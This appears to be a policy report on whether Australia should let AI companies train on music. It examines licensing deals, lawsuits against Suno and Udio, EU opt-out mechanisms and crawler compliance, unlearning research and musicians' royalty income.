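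The Berne Convention would also protect Australian musicians less than foreign ones in Australia. It governs how a country treats foreign works and leaves the protection of domestic works to that country's own law. Parliament could therefore require Australian songwriters to register their objections, and exempt foreign ones, without breaching the convention's ban on formalities. Such a rule would be absurd cultural policy, but the treaty would not protect Australian songwriters from it.

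A musician also could not ask an Australian court to strike down a law because it breached a treaty. Another government would have to bring the complaint, and the remedy might be small. After losing the case about bars and restaurants, the United States paid US$3.3 million to cover three years of harm to European songwriters and did not change its law. Pressure from other governments may matter more before a bill passes. According to the Digital Creators Coalition, the American government was among those that opposed India's statutory licence.

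## Can AI companies license music under the present law?

Whether Australia needs any of these schemes depends partly on whether AI companies can already buy the permission that the Copyright Act requires. Musicians say the companies can but won't, while the companies say no set of contracts could cover everything they copy. Since October 2025, developers of music generators have signed enough deals to show that the musicians are largely right about those products. There is much less evidence that they are right about language models, which are trained on lyrics from all over the web.

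Most of the deals come from the United States and Europe. Australian law would let the same parties sign a contract for training in Australia. But the American sellers negotiated under a law that may not require permission for training, so their deals are an imperfect guide to what would happen in Australia.

### The deals with Udio, Suno and Klay

In June 2024 the three major record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued the developers of the music generators Udio and Suno for copying recordings without permission. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025 and agreed to build a licensed platform with it. Music Business Worldwide's *Music publishers strike AI licensing deals with Udio and KLAY* lists the deals that followed with Warner in November, Merlin in January 2026 and the music publisher Kobalt in April. Sony has no deal with Udio.

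In June 2026 the National Music Publishers' Association (NMPA), an American trade body, agreed an industry-wide licence with Udio for compositions. Each member publisher decides whether to join. The licence gives songs and recordings equal value for training, which publishers had long demanded. The association's president, David Israelite, said Udio had "accepted that it needs permission from publishers and labels".

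Warner also settled with Suno in November 2025. According to the law firm CMS, the terms let Suno train future models on licensed music, give artists control over the use of their identities, and make users pay to download tracks. Le Fil IA's *Suno veut faire la paix avec l’industrie musicale* (2026), an automated summary of French press coverage, reports that Suno launched a new model, v6, on 9 September 2026 in partnership with Warner, BMG and the distributor Believe.

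North State Journal's *Sony, Warner, Universal sign AI music licensing deals with startup Klay* (2025) reported that a smaller company, Klay, had instead licensed music before releasing a product, signing separate agreements with all three majors and their publishing arms in November 2025. In June 2026 Klay reached an agreement in principle with the NMPA.

| Deal | What it covers | Training allowed? | Who can decline? |
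|---|---|---|---|
| Universal and Udio | Recordings and compositions | Yes | Artists, at least over their voices |
| Warner and Udio | Recordings and compositions | Yes | Artists and songwriters, over the use of their voices and songs in new tracks |
| Warner and Suno | Recordings, plus voices if the artist agrees | Yes, for new models | Artists, over their names, likenesses and voices |
| Merlin and Udio | Independent labels' recordings | Yes | Member labels |
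| NMPA and Udio | Compositions | Yes | Member publishers |
| The three majors and Klay | Recordings and compositions | Yes | Not public |

None of these companies has published a price. The labels have reportedly pushed for a payment each time somebody plays a track, as on streaming services, rather than a lump sum.

Several of the deals treat a singer's voice differently from the recording. Training uses the recording, along with millions of others, to teach a model what music sounds like, while a voice licence allows the developer to let users make new songs that sound like that singer. Labels often ask the artist about the voice but not about training. The Line of Best Fit's *Global coalition demands consent in music industry AI agreements* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 29 organisations of artists, songwriters and managers, some of them Australian, complained that their members had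 received letters saying that AI deals already included their work. The law firm Manatt's *What UMG’s AI Partnerships with Udio and Stability AI Mean for Artists* also treats artists' consent to training as an open question.

Other licences are narrower. Universal licensed recordings and songs to Spotify for a tool that lets fans make covers and remixes, according to the law firm Bird & Bird. The deal is evidence that owners will license AI products, but it may not let Spotify train a general music generator.

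### Licences from European collecting societies

Two European collecting societies sell AI licences for musical works, and one of them has published a price. GEMA, the German society, announced in September 2024 that it was asking for 30% of the AI provider's net income, with a minimum payment. A year later STIM, the Swedish society, introduced a licence that combines fees with a share of revenue. It requires developers to use software that traces generated tracks back to the works that influenced them. The first customer for the licence was Songfox, a small Stockholm company.

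GEMA's price is high enough that a company could reasonably try to bargain it down, and it covers only compositions. If recording owners asked for as much, as the NMPA's principle of equal value suggests, a music generator would owe about 60% of its income before paying for computers or staff. Streaming services survive while paying music owners roughly two-thirds of their revenue, so the figure isn't absurd, but running a generator costs more than streaming a file.

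### The count of 274 deals

Music organisations often cite a count of 274 AI licensing deals as proof of a working market. The count comes from a study by the consultancy WPI Economics. The BPI, the British record industry's trade association, commissioned the study and published it on 14 May 2026 to argue against changing copyright law.

The 274 agreements cover all the creative industries. Only 26 of them, less than a tenth, are what Interspace Music's *BPI Report Outlines AI Licensing Recommendations* calls "key deals" in music. The article names 19 AI companies that are parties to those deals, including Suno, Udio, Klay, ElevenLabs, Google and Meta. Some of the 19, such as Sureel and Musical AI, mainly sell technology for tracing how music influences a model's output. Some of the 274 concern content identification or rights management, though most involve generative models trained on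 protected works, according to Interspace Music's *BPI Report Counts 274 AI Licensing Deals Across Creative Industries*.

BPI's *UK music industry on the cusp of AI licensing boom* (2026), the association's own announcement, does not explain how WPI Economics counted the 274 deals. It describes interviews and surveys of music labels and consumers, which are unlikely to have produced a total for news, books and film, so the consultancy probably collected public announcements. For *AI licensing strategy for UK publishers*, researched in the same month, Woods (2026) drew on a deal tracker that contained 73 publicly known agreements. Woods was studying deals relevant to magazine and business publishers, so the two numbers don't contradict each other, but the difference shows how much a total depends on which deals are included. The 274 figure is decent evidence that companies are signing deals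 in many creative fields, but weak evidence of how much music they have licensed for training.

The same study found much less activity among small companies. Of the 31 independent labels that answered its survey, 16% (about five) were exploring AI licences, while 77% were willing to license for uses they considered ethical. A quarter of the medium-sized firms had completed a deal, compared with only 5% of the smaller ones. These percentages are rough because there were so few respondents, but they suggest that AI companies buy from the largest sellers first and may never reach most of the others.

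### How lawsuits led to licences

Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, a legal guide, says that several notable licensing deals grew out of settled lawsuits. All of Udio's and Suno's deals with the major labels did. Copyright licences usually depend on the owner's ability to sue, and streaming services pay for the same reason. A sceptic could say that a developer with no lawsuit to settle would pay less than one trying to end a dangerous case, or nothing, but Klay and Stability AI, which makes image and audio generators, reached agreements with Universal without being in litigation with it.

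The cases that haven't settled are getting larger. In the first case against Suno, the labels named 560 recordings as examples, because Suno would not say what it had trained on. They later got access to the training data and asked to add 61,026 works. On 18 August 2026 the judge refused and suggested a separate suit. Universal and Sony filed one on 18 September over 60,202 recordings, according to *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026), by PayAuthors, a site that tracks copyright cases against AI companies. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work wilfully infringed, so the theoretical maximum in the second suit is about $9 billion.

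In its answer, filed on 20 October, Suno admitted that it had trained its models on millions of recordings and had taken audio from YouTube with a downloading tool. It argued that this was fair use and accused the labels of misusing copyright (PayAuthors, *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit*, 2026). Ten days later it asked the court to pause the second case until the judge decides the fair use question in the first (PayAuthors, *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit*, 2026). Chen's *Suno AI music generator sued again for copyright infringement* (2026) reported that by 8 November, owners of rights in Elvis Presley's and Eminem's music had also sued Suno.

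Sony is the only major label still suing Udio. It filed a second suit in July 2026 over 30,000 tracks, according to Mixmag's *Sony Music sues Udio again, claiming infringement of 30,000 tracks*. In the original case, a judge ordered Udio on 1 December to hand over a sample of its users' prompts and the resulting tracks by 18 December. Bot Mutiny's *Udio Must Give Sony a Sample of Its Prompt Logs* (2026) notes that the order does not rule on infringement.

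GEMA has won twice at first instance in Germany. A Munich court ruled against OpenAI over memorised lyrics in November 2025, and OpenAI's appeal is still pending. On 31 July 2026 the same court ruled largely for GEMA against Suno over six songs, including "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5". The German music site laut.de reports in *KI-Urteil* (2026) that Suno must disclose information about its profits, that the court has not settled damages, and that the ruling is not final. Schwarzkopp (2026) reports in *Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell* that Suno disagreed with the ruling and was considering an appeal.

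The Suno ruling found four infringements:

1. copying the songs for training in the United States
2. reproducing them in Germany, because the model had memorised them
3. making them available to the public by offering the model
4. reproducing them, and communicating them to the public, in the model's output

A German court found Suno liable for copying that took place in America. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) explains that the court took jurisdiction through a German law on collecting societies, then applied American law and rejected Suno's fair use defence, partly because Suno had bypassed YouTube's download restrictions. An American court could still accept that defence, and an Australian court may have no similar basis for hearing such a claim.

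The American ruling on fair use will affect licence prices for companies and copyright owners outside the case. If Suno loses, developers will need licences for past and future models, and owners can charge more. If it wins, an American developer would have less reason to pay for permission to train. Either way, a developer training in Australia would still need permission under Australian law.

### Four years without a request

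APRA AMCOS says no major AI platform has asked to license copyright material in Australia in four years. The Music Network reported that Ormston told a Senate inquiry such licences are "everyday business for us".

The claim about copyright material is too broad if taken literally, because at least one major AI company has bought Australian copyright material. *Australia's creative and media sectors unite at Parliament House* (2026), published by the record industry's own association, ARIA, lists a deal between Google and the Australian news agency AAP, as well as OpenAI's agreements with The Guardian and News Corp. The AAP deal seems mainly to supply current news to Google's chatbot, which is different from a training licence, and the OpenAI agreements are international.

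The claim is more persuasive when it is about music. APRA AMCOS would know whether anyone had asked it for a licence, and the companies describe no such request in their public evidence. Anthropic says it cannot efficiently reach the many smaller owners, but that doesn't explain why a company would not approach a society that exists to license many small owners at once. The ABC's head of content and legal operations, Kate Gilchrist, made a similar point at the October hearing. She called the copyright system "completely adequate to manage the business of AI" and said companies could negotiate the licences they need, according to Reuters' *Australia’s ABC rejects AI copyright carveout, believes already been scraped* (2026).

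But AI companies may have stayed silent for reasons other than unwillingness to pay. A company that trains in the United States and believes that American law lets it do so has no reason to seek a licence in Australia. A developer of language models may not want songs in particular, and may see lyrics as a tiny part of the web pages it collects. A company that makes a music generator can license Australian recordings through Universal or Warner overseas without any Australian organisation hearing about it.

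The claim therefore weakens the companies' argument that they tried to license music and found it impossible, but it doesn't prove that APRA AMCOS could have sold them the licences they needed. A standard offer with a public price, like GEMA's, would put more pressure on the companies than an invitation to call, because they would have to accept it, negotiate or explain their refusal.

### A music generator and a few large catalogues

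A company building a music generator needs a large amount of varied, well-recorded music but doesn't need any particular song, so it can leave out any track whose owner refuses or can't be found.

Recordings are easier to license than compositions. Merlin and the three majors control most commercially important recordings, and Klay signed with all three majors. Compositions often have several writers, each of whom may have a different publisher, and under Australian law one co-owner generally can't license the whole song without the others. A developer with Universal's permission to use a recording may therefore still need consent for the song from Kobalt, Sony's publishing arm and a writer with no publisher. Industry-wide deals such as the NMPA's reduce this problem. APRA AMCOS could make similar deals in Australia if its members authorised it to license training.

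Companies can evidently get the permissions, but it is harder to judge whether the licensed products are good enough to succeed. ElevenLabs, a company best known for synthetic voices, released a music generator in August 2025 that it described as cleared for commercial use, and it announced deals with Merlin and Kobalt. Klay had not launched its platform by June 2026. Suno's v6 should have been the best test, since it came from one of the most popular services and had a major label's backing. But *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Universal and Sony allege Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music. If they are right, v6 doesn't show what a generator can do with licensed music alone.

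Sony has refused to settle with Udio. Some owners will always refuse in a market that allows it, so the refusal does not show that the market has failed. Udio can leave out Sony's recordings and still offer a service using music from two majors, Merlin's members and many publishers. The evidence supports voluntary licensing for music generators, at least for developers that can afford to deal with large owners.

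### A language model and lyrics on the open web

The developer of a general language model has a different problem, because it collects lyrics along with everything else it takes from the web. Lyrics appear on lyrics sites, fan forums, reviews, school assignments and personal blogs. Some of those pages quote a song lawfully, for example under the fair dealing exception for criticism or review. That exception covers the reviewer, but an AI company that copies the page for training needs its own permission or exception.

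British publishers have sold licences to train AI on their text since at least 2023, according to UKSG's *Content Superpower* (2026), which summarises a Publishers Association study. These sales show that a developer will pay for a collection with one owner and obvious value, but not that anyone can license the whole web. OpenAI has bought licences from several publishers while still asking governments for a broad exception, so it evidently regards those deals as an addition to unlicensed text.

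Lyrics are easier to deal with than most of the web because music publishers control the lyrics to most commercially successful songs. A developer could license these in bulk. It could also compare its collected pages with a database of known lyrics and delete any unlicensed matches. This would catch lyrics sites but miss some misquoted verses, translations and songs by writers with no publisher. APRA AMCOS's point about the missing phone call therefore applies to language models too, but only for the lyrics on a page.

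US courts haven't settled whether developers need such licences. Music publishers are suing Anthropic in California for training its Claude models on lyrics. At an October 2026 hearing, the judge seemed open to the fair use defence and said AI-produced "mash-up" lyrics might qualify, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reported that at a later hearing the judge called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained of not getting clear answers about the kinds of output at issue, though neither hearing's remarks are a ruling.

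The companies' complaint is much stronger for the scattered material. No developer has shown that it can find and pay the owners of a web-scale collection one by one, and none of the 274 deals seems to come close to doing so. Under the present Act, a developer's only other lawful choice is to leave out whatever it can't license. In 2025 researchers tried something similar by training two small language models on the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. The models performed about as well as Meta's early Llama models of the same size, which shows that a useful model doesn't require unlicensed text. They were far smaller than the models OpenAI and Anthropic sell, though, so the experiment doesn't establish how much performance a frontier model would lose.

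Some economists think the law should not force that choice. In a study for the European Parliament, Christian Peukert compared how several copyright rules would affect creators, developers and consumers, and favoured a statutory licence. According to Wolters Kluwer's *European Parliament Study Recommends Statutory Licensing as the Optimal Copyright Framework*, Peukert judged copyright by whether it encourages people to create new works, not by whether it protects income from existing ones. Many musicians would object to judging copyright this way.

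## Would an opt-out give musicians control?

Both options in the September slides would let companies train on work that its owner had not "digitally protected". This would give musicians control only if they could attach a refusal to every copy of a song that a developer might collect, and if the developer then found and obeyed it. European Union countries have had to offer an opt-out since 2021, which provides some evidence of how one works.

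### Five ways to refuse

The usual way to opt out is to add a line to a website's robots.txt file. The file can disallow GPTBot, the crawler that collects web pages for OpenAI's training, while still allowing a search engine's crawler. Whoever runs the site controls the file, which covers only that site and doesn't work if a crawler's operator ignores it.

Whoever makes an audio file can add an opt-out to its metadata, alongside the title and the composer's name, and every exact copy will include it. But streaming and video platforms convert uploads into their own formats, which often removes the metadata, and anyone who records a stream gets a file without it.

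A central registry lists works whose owners have opted out. Owners enter their works under the registry operator's rules. In principle one entry covers every copy of a work, but only if developers can match the files they hold to the list. Titles are unreliable for matching because many songs share the same title and uploaders often get titles wrong.

Contract terms can also forbid training. The website or streaming service writes these terms, and they bind only those who have agreed to them, which leaves out a developer that gets the track from somebody else. A crawler may also not be able to process terms written for people.

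Finally, a collecting society can opt out for all its members at once, as Sacem, the French songwriters' society, did in October 2023. Songwriters don't have to do anything themselves, but the opt-out doesn't cover non-members or sound recordings. It also fails in practice if the notice is posted on the society's own website, because a crawler collecting songs from YouTube will never reach it.

### One song and its copies

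The hypothetical songwriter in Hobart owns both copyrights in a song and releases it online. A year later, copies could exist in all of these places:

| Copy | Who sets the instructions to crawlers? | Can the songwriter mark it? |
|---|---|---|
| The songwriter's website | The songwriter or the website host | Usually |
| Streaming services | The service | No |
| Video platforms | The platform | Partly, if it offers owners a setting |
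| Lyric sites | The site's operator | No |
| Fan uploads, such as covers and concert videos | The platform | No, but the songwriter can ask for removal |
| Existing datasets | Nobody, once a developer has the files | No |

Since December 2024, YouTube has had a setting, off by default, that lets owners allow outside companies to train on their videos. The setting does not restrict Google, which owns YouTube, and it can't stop a company from using a downloading tool, as Suno admitted doing. If a dataset consists of links, the songwriter can break the link by deleting the original video, but this does not remove any audio that developers have already downloaded.

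The songwriter can reliably mark only the copy on the website, which is probably the one a developer needs least. The Creators' Rights Alliance, a British coalition, made this objection in October, calling opting out every copy "insurmountable, if not impossible" (*Alliance members write joint letter to the Australian Government*, 2026). *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) adds that owners can't opt out of every AI system. The objection is very strong against robots.txt and metadata, but weaker against a registry that identifies the song itself.

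### Whether crawlers obey

Robots.txt is a request that a crawler can technically ignore. Kim and colleagues watched 130 self-declared bots for 40 days and found that the bots obeyed stricter instructions less often (cited in *Get In, Decide, Prove*, 2026).

The most quoted figures come from TollBit, which sells websites tools to monitor AI bots and charge them for access, and so benefits from concern about these bots. TollBit (2025) reported that 13.26% of AI bot requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3% in late 2024. Digiday gave TollBit's figure for the last quarter of 2025 as 30%, though press accounts of that number differ.

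In the first half of 2026, about 15% of AI page fetchers reached pages that European sites had disallowed, according to TollBit findings reported in PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs* (2026). A page fetcher opens a single page to answer a chatbot user's question, whereas a training crawler gathers material for a future model. OpenAI says robots.txt may not apply to its fetcher because a person started the request, but it tells site owners to disallow GPTBot in the file to keep their material out of training. Anthropic says all three of its bots obey the file.

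These numbers therefore don't measure how often training crawlers disobey robots.txt, and they may well overstate it. But they also miss bots that pose as human visitors. TollBit (2026) found that many companies that sell scraping services don't follow robots.txt by default. A developer could run a crawler that follows robots.txt and buy the rest of its data from one of these companies.

Blocking crawlers in the network is stronger, because it keeps out an identified crawler even if its operator doesn't cooperate. Cloudflare, a network company that serves more than 20% of web domains, began blocking training crawlers by default on 15 September 2026, but only for new domains and only on pages that carry advertising. It can't block crawlers from copies of a song on sites it doesn't serve.

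Websites that block AI crawlers can also lose visitors. PPC Land reports research from Rutgers and Wharton, two American business schools, in which news publishers that blocked them lost roughly 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. A musician who needs new listeners might also worry about this, although OpenAI uses separate crawlers for training and search and lets sites block the training crawler while allowing the search one.

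### How many European sites opt out

*Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) measured how often websites use the EU opt-out. The study crawled about 3.4 million sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026. The share of sites carrying a refusal ranged from 0.7% in Germany to 3.8% in the Czech Republic.

Most of the difference between the German and Czech rates came from one company. Shoptet, a platform for online shops, began adding a line against AI training to its customers' robots.txt files in August or September 2026. Customers can change it, but 60% to 67% of Shoptet's Czech, Slovak and Hungarian shops had the line. Shoptet's template accounted for 78% of all Czech opt-outs. Where owners had to opt out themselves, no more than 2.1% did so, and on Squarespace, a website builder, the rate was 0.19%.

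The true rates are probably somewhat higher, because Lawenda's lists came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, which leaves out sites that block its crawler. In a random sample of Slovak sites, 4.3% opted out, compared with 2.9% on the list.

Most of these sites belong to ordinary businesses, which have less reason than a songwriter to care about AI training. Their owners may not know about the opt-out, may not mind, or may want AI systems to find them. The low opt-out rates therefore don't show that owners agree to training, but they do show that most sites end up with whatever the default is, which supports the musicians' worry about owners who do nothing.

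Popular sites opted out 4 to 13 times as often as less popular sites. If musicians behaved similarly, an Australian opt-out would mainly protect artists with managers and labels, while independent musicians would supply most of the free training data.

### What counts as a valid refusal

Even if an owner refuses, the refusal may have no legal effect. For online material, the EU directive gives "machine-readable means" as the way to refuse. Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025) explains that courts have read this phrase differently. In late 2024 an Amsterdam court required a refusal that automated systems could detect and process. In October 2025 a Danish court accepted a refusal made in a policy on a public web page, which banned scraping or data mining. Neither case was about AI training.

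The case closest to the musicians' situation involves LAION, the non-profit that also made the larger music list. In 2021, while building a dataset of images and captions, LAION downloaded a picture by the photographer Robert Kneschke from a stock photo agency whose terms banned automated downloading. In 2024 a Hamburg court suggested that a refusal written in ordinary language could be machine-readable, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Kneschke vs. LAION*.

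On 10 December 2025 the appeal court disagreed, holding that a machine must be able to interpret a refusal well enough to skip the work automatically, and that the agency's terms didn't meet this standard in 2021. Software now understands ordinary sentences much better, so the same words might pass today. According to ECIJA's *The Higher Regional Court of Hamburg strengthens the European model* (2026), the claimant has to prove that the refusal was machine-readable when the work was copied. That would be hard for a musician, who would need to know when a developer copied the song and what the developer's software could read at the time.

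According to Grünecker's *AI and Copyright*, the court accepted that an agency's refusal can in principle protect the photographer too. By the same reasoning, a valid refusal by a label or distributor might protect the songwriter. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V* lists the case as pending at Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

The EU's highest court has yet to rule. On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who gives the court non-binding advice, concluded that the exception generally covers the training of large language models, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). The case concerns Google's use of a Hungarian publisher's articles, and Szpunar thought its questions about training were hypothetical. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he also warned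 that some views on such questions were provisional. If the judges agree with him, opting out will be the main way for European copyright owners to keep lawfully accessible work out of these models.

### Enforcement in Europe

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for finding and respecting opt-outs. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Wolters Kluwer. The AI Office, the EU body that supervises these developers, gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, so there has been little time to see whether the threat of fines makes developers comply.

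Developers must also publish a summary of their training data. According to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026), the summary includes the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, with a shorter list for small companies. A songwriter could learn that a developer had scraped a lyrics site, but not whether it took a particular song. The songwriter's own website would rarely be large enough to appear. The Commission recommends that developers give copyright owners more detail on request, but doesn't require it.

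There is still no agreed set of formats for opting out. Companies that sign a voluntary EU code promise to obey robots.txt, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the status of other signals as unsettled. The European Commission consulted on a list of protocols that developers should recognise. It evaluated seven and found strong disagreement, according to CEPIC's *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We?*. Engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains the robots.txt standard, have been trying to agree on a common vocabulary for AI preferences, but the vocabulary was still a draft in September, according to *terms.txt* (2026).

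News/Media Alliance told Prime Minister Albanese that European experience shows opt-outs "don't work in practice". That describes the current situation fairly, since owners can't be sure that a refusal will count or find out whether a developer obeyed it. But opt-outs may work better in future, because the fines are new and the European Commission is studying a better kind of registry.

### Why Britain backed away

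In December 2024 the British government proposed a text and data mining exception with an opt-out and called it its preferred option. It acknowledged in its consultation paper that robots.txt applies to whole sites and can't give owners control over individual works. The government hoped that better tools and more transparency from developers would solve this problem.

The government received about 11,500 responses. Among people who used the online form, 88% wanted the law to require licences in all cases, and 3% supported the government's option. These figures show that the plan had very little support among the people who would have had to use the opt-out, but they don't measure public opinion, because creative organisations had campaigned hard. In March 2026 the government said it no longer had a preferred option.

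The Creators' Rights Alliance credits Britain's retreat from an opt-out to overwhelming opposition from the creative industries and beyond. This is a campaigner's account, but the timing fits it. The retreat is evidence about the politics of an opt-out and the lack of ready tools. It doesn't prove that a good registry is impossible, because Britain never built or tested an opt-out.

### Songs already in a trained model

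An opt-out registered after a model is trained comes too late for that model, because the song isn't stored in a separate part that developers could delete. The only sure remedy is to remove the song from the training data and train the model again, which costs far too much to do for each request. Developers could reduce the cost by splitting the data into parts, training a separate model on each and combining the models' answers. They would then need to retrain only the model that had learned from the song. But each model would learn from less data, which tends to make the combined system worse.

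Researchers have also tried "unlearning", which means further training that makes a model less likely to reproduce chosen material. Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested several methods on language models and found that the methods mostly hid the material without removing it. The models kept 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge on average, but the figure rose to 83% after the researchers compressed the models by storing their numbers less precisely, a common way to make models cheaper to run. Research on unlearning in music generators is at a much earlier stage.

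Developers can also filter a model's output and block tracks that closely match a known recording. This may be enough for a musician whose main fear is a near-copy of a song. Filtering doesn't remove what the model learned from the song, and anyone who downloads a publicly released model can run it without the filter. Even successful removal might not settle a legal claim over the original copying. The full title of *Position* (2026) states that there is "No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training".

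The date an opt-out takes effect therefore matters to musicians almost as much as the opt-out itself. If companies could train on songs from the day the law passed, while owners were still learning how to register, the owners would permanently lose control of most existing songs.

### The best case for an opt-out

A well-built registry would avoid many of these failures. The European Commission's study looks at one that uses fingerprinting, in which software reduces a recording to a short numerical summary of its sound. The summary survives changes of format, so it can identify a track under the wrong title. YouTube already uses this technique to find copies of songs in users' videos. An Australian version could work like this:

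1. The owner, or a label, distributor or collecting society acting for the owner, sends the recording to the registry.
2. The registry makes a fingerprint and stores it with the refusal.
3. Before each training run, the developer checks its collection against the registry and deletes every match.
4. An independent auditor inspects the developer's file lists and tests the process with planted tracks.
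5. A regulator fines developers that skip the check.

Registering an opt-out could take a musician almost no effort. A distributor could include the option on the form that musicians already fill in to release a song, and APRA AMCOS could register its members' works in bulk. Australia's Do Not Call Register works on the same principle. Telemarketers check their lists against it and face penalties for calling the numbers on it.

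Supporters of an opt-out can also point out that developers can ignore a rule requiring permission first. Suno trained on millions of recordings without asking, and the labels had to sue to find out which. A developer willing to ignore an opt-out registry would probably ignore a duty to ask as well. Under either rule, somebody has to detect the copying, prove it and impose a penalty. A registry with real audits could easily protect independent musicians better than the present law, which gives them a right to refuse that few can afford to enforce.

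This argument is strong against the current law, but Parliament could add audits, file lists and fines to a permission-first law too. If both kinds of law had the same enforcement, the remaining difference would be how they treat mistakes. If a song is missing from the registry, or the software fails to match it, an opt-out law would probably treat the copying as lawful. Under a permission-first law the same copying is an infringement, so the developer has a reason to be careful.

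Fingerprints would produce many such mistakes. They work well for exact recordings but much less so for covers and concert videos, which sound different but use the same musical work. Lyrics need a separate system that compares text.

### What good design could fix

Musicians object that an opt-out is hard to use, easy to ignore and too late. A good scheme could go a long way towards answering all of this if it included several features:

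- One free refusal covers every copy of a work, including copies in existing datasets.
- The owner of either the song or the recording can refuse.
- Societies, labels and distributors can refuse in bulk.
- Training can't start until owners have had notice and time to respond.
- Developers keep full file lists, and owners can search them.
- If a developer can't show that it checked the registry, it loses the protection of the exception.

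Bulk refusal matters most because Lawenda's figures suggest that few people will opt out on their own. But if every distributor and society refused by default, AI companies would need permission first for most released music and would gain little from the new law. If the government banned blanket refusals to prevent this, individual musicians would again have to opt out themselves. Registration also raises the treaty question about formalities, and it is still unsettled in Europe whether a platform's default counts as the owner's own decision.

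However an opt-out is designed, it lets AI companies train on the work of owners who don't register an objection. Some owners will never hear of the registry, including the heirs of dead songwriters, musicians overseas and amateurs who posted a few songs years ago. Publicity and long notice periods would reduce their number, but companies could still train on the work of those who remained unaware. A First Nations community with authority over a song may not own its copyright, and so may have no standing to register it. The alliance's founders want AI companies to ask before they copy, which an opt-out is meant to make unnecessary.

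## How much money would reach musicians?

A payment scheme would cover musicians who choose to stay in it and those who never heard they could opt out. AI companies have reportedly offered $350 million a year, the only public figure for such a fund. That would probably give most songwriters at most a few hundred dollars a year. Voluntary deals could pay some musicians much more, but labels and publishers receive most of that money first and have not said how they will share it.

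### What copyright pays now

APRA AMCOS collected $857.4 million in the year to June 2026 and paid out $755.7 million, according to its *25-26 Year in Review* (2026). It had 63,880 members who earned royalties in Australia, a little under half of its 135,344 members across Australia and New Zealand.

APRA AMCOS paid out about $692 million in 2024–25, of which $121 million, or 17.5%, went directly to Australian songwriters, according to its *Annual Transparency Report*. Publishers in Australia received $354 million and overseas societies $139 million. The publishers pass some of their money on to Australian songwriters, but many are local branches of global companies and also collect for foreign songs. About 60,000 members earned royalties in Australia that year, so the average direct payment was roughly $2,000. APRA AMCOS doesn't publish a median, which would be much lower because a few hits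 earn so much.

The best recent figures for musicians' overall incomes come from *The Bass Line* (2026), an annual series by Creative Australia, the federal arts agency. Its first edition put the median artist's music income at $14,700 in 2023–24, and Creative Australia found that the top quarter of earners earned about 82% of the total. The Music reported that royalties made up 23% of artists' income, which would be about $3,400 for a median artist with an average mix of work. Live performance brought in about twice as much as royalties.

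More than 300 musicians took part in a smaller survey by the musicians' section of the union MEAA, according to Beat's *MEAA survey exposes widespread exploitation in $9 billion music industry* (2025). Nearly half earned less than $15,000 a year from music, and 31% earned less than $6,900, according to Blunt Magazine. Musicians with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, but the result is close to Creative Australia's median.

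Artists' total income rose 0.9% to $877 million in 2024–25, according to the second edition of The Bass Line, as reported in Creative Australia's *Music education emerges as a major economic driver* (2026). Royalties contributed only $1 million of the increase, according to The Music's *'The Bass Line' Report*, in a year when APRA AMCOS's revenue grew by about $48 million. The two figures measure different things, since artists' royalties also include money from labels. Still, the gap suggests that copyright revenue can rise substantially while Australian musicians receive very little more.

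### Two forecasts from 2024

In August 2024 APRA AMCOS published a forecast by Goldmedia, a German consultancy, which had surveyed more than 4,200 of the society's members and modelled the market. Goldmedia estimated that by 2028 generative AI would put 23% of music creators' revenue in Australia and New Zealand at risk, and that their cumulative loss by then would be $519 million.

Four months later, CISAC, the international confederation of collecting societies, published a global forecast by the consultancy PMP Strategy. PMP estimated that 24% of music creators' revenue would be at risk in 2028 and that they would lose €10 billion over five years. By 2028, AI-generated music would take about 20% of streaming services' revenue and 60% of the revenue of music libraries, which sell ready-made tracks to film and advertising producers.

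Both studies assumed that the law would not make AI companies pay, and both depended on a guess about how many listeners and customers would switch to AI-generated music. In 2024 there was little evidence to support any particular guess. The sponsors also had a reason to want a large number, because they were campaigning for AI companies to buy licences. The two forecasts are very close, but they do not independently confirm each other, because the consultancies made similar assumptions about the same few markets.

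### What has happened since

AI-generated tracks rose from 10% of Deezer's daily uploads in January 2025 to 44% in April 2026, but listening to them has grown much less. Excluding streams that Deezer judged fraudulent, they made up only 0.15% to 0.45% of total streams in April 2026. That share would have to grow more than fortyfold to reach the 20% that PMP Strategy forecasts by 2028. Deezer is only one service, but these figures make the streaming forecast look much too high.

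Royalty totals have kept rising. APRA AMCOS's payments grew by 10.6% in 2025–26. In November, *CISAC meldet zum 100. weltweite Rekordeinnahmen bei Tantiemen* (Schlinger, 2026) reported that worldwide collections rose by about 11% in CISAC's latest annual figures. Part of that rise was a one-off effect from the MLC, the American body that collects streaming royalties for songwriters and publishers.

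Rising totals don't refute the forecasts, which compared creators' income in 2028 with what they would have earned without AI. Revenue can grow and still fall short of that level. The totals also combine very different kinds of work. APRA AMCOS's increase came partly from subscription video, up 25.7%, and from concerts, up 15.8%, and AI-generated tracks do not yet compete much with stadium tours. The forecasters expected the heaviest losses in library music, but no public Australian figures show what has happened to it. The American Dollar's lawsuit against Suno concerns this part of the market, but it is one duo's allegation.

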